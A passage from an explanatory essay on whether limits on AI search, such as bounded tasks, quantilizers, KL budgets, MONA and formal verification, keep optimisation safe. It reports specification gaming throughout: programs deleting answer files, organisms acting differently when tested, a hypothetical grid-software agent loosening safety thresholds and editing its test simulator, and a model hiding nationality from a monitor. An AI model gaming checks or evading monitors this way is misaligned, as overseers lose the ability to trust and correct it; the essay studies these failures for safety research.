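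Other circuits from the same project depended on equipment in the room in stranger ways. One stopped working if somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because the circuit was using the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, had already evolved a circuit on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task, which was to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock. Many people thought this was impossible, because each cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones the circuit had to time. The search was strictly bounded. A string of 1,800 bits completely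 described each design, and no setting of those bits could damage the chip.

After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly and needed only 32 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected they were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A human engineer would not have found this design, because engineers treat such cells as logic gates and prevent stray interactions so that they can work out what a circuit will do.

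The circuit was less fragile than people tend to claim. It worked over the whole ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, and made occasional errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

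### Limits that hold and still fail

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in this field. In several stories, the system stayed within the stated limit, but the limit did not guarantee what the researchers thought it did.

In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry, a neural network that had evolved by playing, won many games by making legal moves very far from all the other pieces. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Their programmers had assumed that an opponent would play near the existing pieces. The network's outputs were limited to legal moves on the board, but those moves still affected the computer's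 memory.

Limits on effort can fail in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. To stop candidate programs from running forever, researchers capped the processor time each could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. The researchers wanted to limit how long a program took to finish, but they had limited processor time, which usually increases with it.

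In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing. The researchers hadn't expected a program under repair to alter these files, so they hadn't prevented it.

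The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to impose a limit by testing. He wanted to prevent the self-copying programs he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When he made the test inputs random, some programs evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so a fair number still passed the test. He eventually solved the problem by measuring speeds in the main environment instead.

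Some of these surprises are welcome. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground. The algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

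These stories show what can happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits". They also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look obvious. Researchers could generally close the loopholes once they found them.

A search can escape its bounds only if it varies something that affects a part of the world the designers overlooked, and its score favours the result. Layzell's experiment met both conditions because it rewired a physical board and rewarded strong signals. Arbital imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An ordinary chess engine could not do this, because it varies only imaginary moves and scores only imaginary positions, so it has no way to select for radio transmission. Bird and Layzell make a similar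 point about simulated circuits. The experimenter decides in advance what can affect the circuit, so it cannot become a radio if the simulation has no radio waves. The GenProg candidates had more freedom because they were real programs on a real computer, with permission to delete files. A general AI agent with command-line access has similar freedom, and its training data also include explanations of how computers and radios work.

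### Can a general system have a bounded task?

A general system could be able to do almost anything and still have only a small job to do. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails this definition because there is always another paperclip to make. "Fill this cauldron" may also fail it, because an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible that the cauldron was full would have a reason to add another bucket of water. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted broom keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

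In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for bounded tasks. He argues that people can have all the benefits of general intelligence without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. They could instead build many AI services, each doing a particular job with limited time and resources. One of the jobs would be developing new services, so together they could learn to do anything.

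Drexler claims that stronger optimisation can make such services safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't help it go fast. Similarly, if developers penalise a service for using computing power and causing side effects, optimising harder will remove more of the abilities it doesn't need. The service isn't rewarded for effects that are far away or long after the job is finished, so it has no reason to plan for them. He adds that developers can limit what a service knows even if they can't understand how it works inside. For example, a service that knew physics but no language couldn't deduce the contents of a Wikipedia article.

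Drexler's comparison with race cars no longer fits current practice well. Companies now sell general models that can both translate text and plan a vehicle's route, because one broad model can serve many customers, whereas Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route. His separate argument that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task fits better. The limits now tend to come from the software around a model. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025) describes AI agents that companies package as services, with bounded domains and controlled access to outside tools. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that work within resource budgets, decide when to stop and refer some decisions to human supervisors. These measures restrict what a model does on a particular job without removing its other abilities.

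Developers can penalize a system only for side effects that they measure, and the GenProg researchers weren't measuring deleted files. Removing the usual means of solving a problem can also lead a search to unusual ones. Thompson's evolved circuit had no clock and relied on stray electrical effects, and Layzell's had no capacitors and relied on nearby computers.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the theory with Drexler, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services will be hard to make safe, while weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many difficult tasks don't divide neatly. For example, Ngo wrote his comments while keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Even if tasks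 could be divided this way, another service would have to decide which services to use and in what order. It would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, so it might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Its owners might also give it a goal such as "maximise shareholder value" and remove the people who were slowing it down. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

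A possible reply is that a service with a bounded task, like the assistant with a spreadsheet to finish by five o'clock, has little reason to seek resources. Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* makes this argument, except for subgoals that would help before the service reaches its bound. For example, an AI with a year to develop a drug might gain a great deal from acquiring more computers. Time limits therefore work best on short jobs, so they do less to answer Ngo's objection, which is about long ones.

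Much of this disagreement depends on how much performance people give up when they keep a search narrow. Thompson's circuit used remarkably few components, but 25 years later Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* found no mainstream use of evolved hardware. Manufacturers need designs that work on every chip and in every room, so they had good reason to prefer circuits they understood. In mathematics, wide search has been very successful, and the AI that coordinated about 60 subagents while working on the Riemann hypothesis closely resembles Ngo's overseer.

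A search can cover a wide range of ideas while allowing only a narrow range of actions. In mathematics, for example, operators can let an AI try any line of argument but do nothing except write a proof. It is harder to restrict an AI this way when it runs a company, because it often can't find out whether a supplier is reliable without placing an order, or whether customers will pay a higher price without raising the price.

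## Does limiting the search make a system safer?

Designers who can't restrict an AI to harmless actions can still limit how hard it searches, or how far it departs from what people would normally do. These limits can make a system safer, and for some of them we can calculate by how much. But the protection is often weaker than it looks, and the limits also reduce performance.

### Why the highest score can mislead

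Designers usually give a system a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that may differ from the goal they have in mind. For instance, a company that wants a useful chatbot might have it write several drafts of each answer and send the one a scoring program rates highest. The scoring program makes mistakes, and the more drafts it compares, the more it will overrate the winner.

Suppose each draft's score is its real value to the user plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the highest-scoring draft's score is error. The best of ten drafts scores about 2.2 on average and has a real value of 1.1, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and has a real value of 2.7. The wider search increases the gap between score and value, but it still gives the user a better answer on average.

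A wider search does harm when a few drafts score very high but have very low value. Suppose instead that the scores of ordinary drafts are exactly right, but one draft in 1,000 cites an impressive study that doesn't exist. The program gives that draft a score of 10, but the draft's real value is −10.

| Drafts compared | Chance that an invented study wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average value |
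|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The user does best with 30 to 40 drafts. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the value falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The winning draft also becomes harder to predict for someone who knows what the chatbot normally writes, because a search through many drafts picks out ones the chatbot rarely produces.

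### Over-optimised reward models

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system optimises such a model too hard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored those answers with the large model.

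The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. Random error alone, as in the first chatbot example, would never make real value fall as the score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the small models had trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then favour answers that are far too long.

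The fall was quite predictable. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to results from choosing the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the pattern may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

Some newer training methods learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that one of the 2022 curves also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

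More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people and the smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement they could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest case of their theory, where every comparison is relevant to every question, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 37%. (A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results about as well, but growth in proportion to the data did not fit at all.)

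For very capable systems, it may be unrealistic to collect enough data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, the agent will do worse than one that knows nothing unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want.

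Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns its reward by reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator that tests its code. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

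The proof assumes that an agent that knows how good one outcome is can infer nothing about how good any other outcome is, or at most can infer something about others in the same group. This is a strong assumption, because someone who learns that a blackout is bad for Leeds can infer that it would be bad for York.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint does better than an agent that knows nothing, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem guarantees that a useful limit exists but doesn't give designers a way to find it.

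### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that can work even if nobody knows what the proxy has left out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post introducing her work, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's method starts from a *base distribution*, the spread of actions a trusted source would take in the same situation. In stock trading, this could be the trades a firm's human traders might make. A *quantilizer* ranks these trades by expected profit, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from it at random.

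Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the traders would make trade $a$. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction, so it has to multiply the remaining probabilities by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1. Its own probability of making any trade, $Q(a)$, is therefore never more than $D(a)/q$. If trade $a$ does an amount of harm $c(a)$, which can be zero but not negative, then the expected harm satisfies

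$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The right-hand side is $1/q$ times the average harm the traders themselves would do. If the traders rarely cause a crash, nobody has to define one or estimate how much harm it would do. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low.

Suppose the traders would cause a disaster once in a million trades. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer will cause one at most once in 10,000 trades. It reaches that limit if every disastrous trade is in the top 1% for expected profit, which is plausible if the way to make the most money is to break the market. Over 10,000 trades, the traders would have about a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the quantilizer's could be as high as

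$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The risk can be even higher when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it needs three unusual trades in a row, and the traders would make each one 1% of the time, so their chance of making all three is one in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at every step could make each trade with certainty, so the bound on the disaster's probability rises to 100%. The firm could restore the limit of one in 10,000 by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but the AI would then have only one chance to improve on the traders instead of one at every step.

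*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that benefits missing from the proxy can also undermine the guarantee. The guarantee holds if the missing effects are harms, or benefits of limited size. If the missing benefits can be arbitrarily large, the traders' average could be good despite equally large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful trades and discard the beneficial ones.

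Carey tested the method in three simple games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations achieved the real goal better than ordinary agents did in all three games. Compared with a system that simply imitated the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did clearly better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

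### A limit on the average

Developers of language models usually rely on a looser limit, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This measures how far a trained model has moved from the original one. If the original gives answer $y$ a probability of $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained model gives it $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

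Divergence is measured in nats and is zero for two identical models. Developers can penalize divergence in the model's reward or set a maximum for it.

Taking the best-scoring of $n$ samples shifts a model's output distribution from the original by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. For $n = 100$, this is about 3.6 nats. Researchers often treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, no matter how many samples one takes.

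Best-of-100 limits disasters about as well as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. It can choose a disastrous answer only if one turns up among its samples, and the chance that 100 samples include a one-in-a-million answer is at most one in 10,000.

A KL budget of 3.6 nats permits far worse if there is no other restriction. Suppose a model raises the probability of the disaster from one in a million to $p$, and scales down everything else to make room. It spends

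$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}$$

For $p = 0.3$, this comes to $3.78 - 0.25 = 3.53$ nats, which is within the budget. The model could therefore cause the disaster 30% of the time, 3,000 times as often as best-of-100 could.

The two limits differ this much because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Making the disaster 300,000 times as likely contributes $\ln 300{,}000$, or 12.6 nats, weighted by the 30% chance that the model chooses it. A quantilizer limits the ratio itself for every action. A model that maximises its reward would use its whole KL allowance to make one disaster more likely only if that disaster scored far above everything else, but a flawed proxy can produce such scores.

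Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out actions to which the original model gives a probability of exactly zero, because any chance of taking one would make the divergence infinite. This helps little with language models, which give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The penalty did not improve the model's answers for a given amount of divergence, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get similar results, so the same KL budget can allow quite different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger budget risks over-optimising.

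### Imitating someone trustworthy

The trusted source is often a person or a group, but the base distribution usually comes from a model that imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator may give little protection.

Suppose a careful nurse would never give a certain injection. A model trained to imitate the nurse still assigns the injection a small probability, because its training data can't rule it out. A second model that copies the first exactly has zero divergence from the first model but infinite divergence from the nurse.

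This matters most in situations that the nurse never faced. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every explanation of the nurse's behaviour that a computer program could express. Each additional bit in a program halves its initial weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

Adding a clause such as "once a message dated 2030 arrives, do whatever earns the most reward" to any explanation that fits the nurse's records produces a new explanation that fits them just as well, provided no such message has arrived yet. If the clause adds 20 bits to the program (a real one would probably need more), the new explanation has about a millionth of the old one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the message and then pursue reward by any means, for a total penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), however long it continues.

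More records of the nurse's behaviour would help little. They would rule out clauses about events that have already happened, but there would nearly always be another simple event that hadn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly with time, so the safe budget does too.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the base model, also Mixtral, by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

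With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing that pattern used almost none. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

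Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation did not help. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A developer who looked only at the average divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that the people it imitates would rarely follow. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour seen in one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations keep answering with silence even that often. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, though, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that the best ways to earn reward are simple.

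The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an injection probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the cautious imitator gives it 0%, so no KL budget permits it. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models, and a person would have to be available to answer the requests for help.

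### Rewarding steps in advance

Developers can also limit how far ahead training teaches a system to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. A system can therefore learn to set up a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in a later one. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes preventing later rewards from strengthening earlier steps.

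MONA trains each step using only its immediate reward, $r^I$, and an overseer's approval, $r^A$, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later on. In situation $s$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

What happens afterwards doesn't affect the training of that step. The system can still learn to work towards a distant goal, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

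Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where cheating earns a higher reward. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for each test the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so it got high scores even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got lower scores but wrote better programs.

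In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten versions to decide whether to approve each loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewritten applications. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

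The last environment was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers trained the agent to optimize over more future steps, it became more likely to block the camera.

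In these environments, the overseer didn't need to detect the cheating. But the protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide each loan, and approved a summary if the decision was right. The model soon learned once again to signal nationality through tone.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which gets harder as a system becomes able to do serious harm with a single email or command. And a system might pursue a harmful plan for reasons unrelated to this stage of its training.

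### What the limits cost

MONA's main drawback is that it can miss solutions that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to learn. The drawback would be greater if the overseer had to think of every step herself, but judging a plan is easier than producing one, so she could approve a clever plan that she would never have found. Still, an overseer in the 11th century would have had no reason to approve the drawing of an air conditioner. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

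AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, so a quantilizer with human play as its base distribution and $q = 0.01$ would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it correctly rated the move the best on the board. Best-of-100 would play it no more often. To be certain of playing the move, the quantilizer would need $q = 0.0001$, and then a one-in-a-million disaster could happen once in every 100 actions. A KL budget of 3.6 nats would allow the move about 47% of the time, but it would also allow the disaster 30% of the time.

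None of these methods can distinguish a brilliant action from a disastrous one if both are rare and score highly. In Go, this doesn't matter much, because the final score is exactly what the players care about, and limiting AlphaGo's search would only have made it play worse. A company that judges its AI by quarterly profit has more reason to accept a limit, since profit leaves out much of what the company and everyone else care about. The company could loosen the limit if it had a reliable way to check an unfamiliar plan before acting on it.

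## Can an unforeseen output be checked before it is used?

Designers can also let a system search without restriction and use only the answers that pass a check. *Verification* means checking that an output or a system has a stated property, whether or not anyone foresaw the output. It is most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society, reportedly without saying a word. He worked out $2^{67}-1$ on one blackboard, and on another he multiplied

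$$193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

The results were the same. Cole later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone in the audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes without trusting him or knowing his method. Computers have widened the gap between the effort of finding factors and the effort of checking them. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 core-years of computing, and a laptop can multiply the factors back together in far less than a second.

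Some answers are about as hard to check as they are to find. A beginner can confirm that a chess move gives checkmate, but a player can confirm that a quiet move is the best one only by ruling out all the others.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematical proofs are hard to find but easy to check if they are written out in enough detail. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does it.

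In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A program can check each step by comparing formulas, without any information about where the argument is going. If every step is valid, the conclusion is true, however unusual the proof. No program can determine the truth of every mathematical statement, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, but a checker only has to examine the proof it is given.

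In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check of a proof. If the kernel works correctly, nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But kernels can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem.

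### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to every complex number except $s = 1$. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which implies that the prime numbers stay close to a known average spacing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026.

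Alpöge had worked on the announced proof with Claude for months. He guided the general approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The hardest part of the argument bounds a sum over the primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* explains that, for primes up to $x$, this part chains together about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links. Alpöge says Claude suggested the chain's length.

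Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but had not expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge such a release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He said people should ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

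The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions within a day. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have tailored the statement to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy of it, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

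Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check at the University of Waterloo, using an independent kernel, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so they did not depend on any additional unproved assumptions.

None of this required anyone to believe Alpöge, and his false claim about the argument's length had no bearing on whether the theorem was true. He first wrote that the full argument filled more than 250,000 pages, and later admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

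On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months studying it. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. People couldn't yet rely on Masullo's proof, but they could rely on Alpöge's even though they had barely begun to read it.

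### Certainty before understanding

Mathematicians knew by November 21 that the proof was correct, but took much longer to work out why the theorem was true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from AI models, and its second version, dated November 22, still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying soon afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

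On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. By the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including a five-hour comparison in which six kernels accepted it. Progress then slowed. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026) found that more than 2,000 later edits had hardly shortened a longer, more readable edition. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it still lacked a proof of one essential estimate.

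Some people think that Alpöge should have waited, or that he has not produced a proof at all. Brian Conrad, the mathematician who had been reading Masullo's draft, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog. The post argues that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was not possible in the past, and that mathematicians can start learning from this one.

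De Toffoli and Duede have a good point about what mathematics is for, but someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can still rely on the check. Anyone who doesn't understand an answer has only the check to go on, so they need to know exactly what it covers.

### What a check leaves out

A check covers only the stated property, and it is easy to state the wrong one. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. His two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An expert would notice this quickly, but a statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as the formal classification of finite simple groups does, is harder to check.

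A valid proof can also establish less than the headline result. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results included Lean code for 290 theorems, but Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Torres describes a mismatch that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Checking the Lean proof therefore did not show that the written one was sound.

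Even when the theorem is stated correctly, checking the proof does not show how the system found it. Williams recounts an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis by turning the solar system into computing hardware. Lean checks only the finished proof, so it would accept that AI's proof as readily as Alpöge's and would not detect the dangerous behaviour that came before it.

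A correct output can also be harmful. If an AI factored the number behind a bank's encryption key, anyone could confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, and a thief could use it. Yudkowsky worries about a broader case. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

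Checking an output can itself have side effects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files.

### Goals that nobody can state, and answers that need a trial

Suppose an AI proposes a new tax policy, and a government wants to check that the policy would do no harm. The government first has to decide whose losses count, how many years to look ahead, and what to compare the policy with. People who agree on all the facts may disagree about these choices. The government could check a narrower claim, such as "no household on a below-average income will pay more next year", but a policy could pass this test and still bankrupt hospitals.

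Other goals are easy to state but hard to check in advance. A shop can aim to keep 95% of its customers after a price rise, but it can't tell whether it will by studying the new price. Similarly, the 11th-century observer couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, but could have felt the result once somebody had built the machine.

A trial is a good check if its effects are small or reversible. A shop can raise the price for 1% of its customers and lower it again if they leave. But nobody can unsend a confidential email or recall a virus from the wild. People have to decide on such actions before the first trial, when they know least about what will happen.

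### Judges who make mistakes

People often judge an answer themselves when no formal check exists. An occasional mistake may seem tolerable, but it matters a great deal if good answers are rare. Suppose a fraction $g$ of an AI's candidate answers are good, and a judge accepts all of those plus a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The share of accepted answers that are good is

$$\frac{g}{g + f(1-g)}$$

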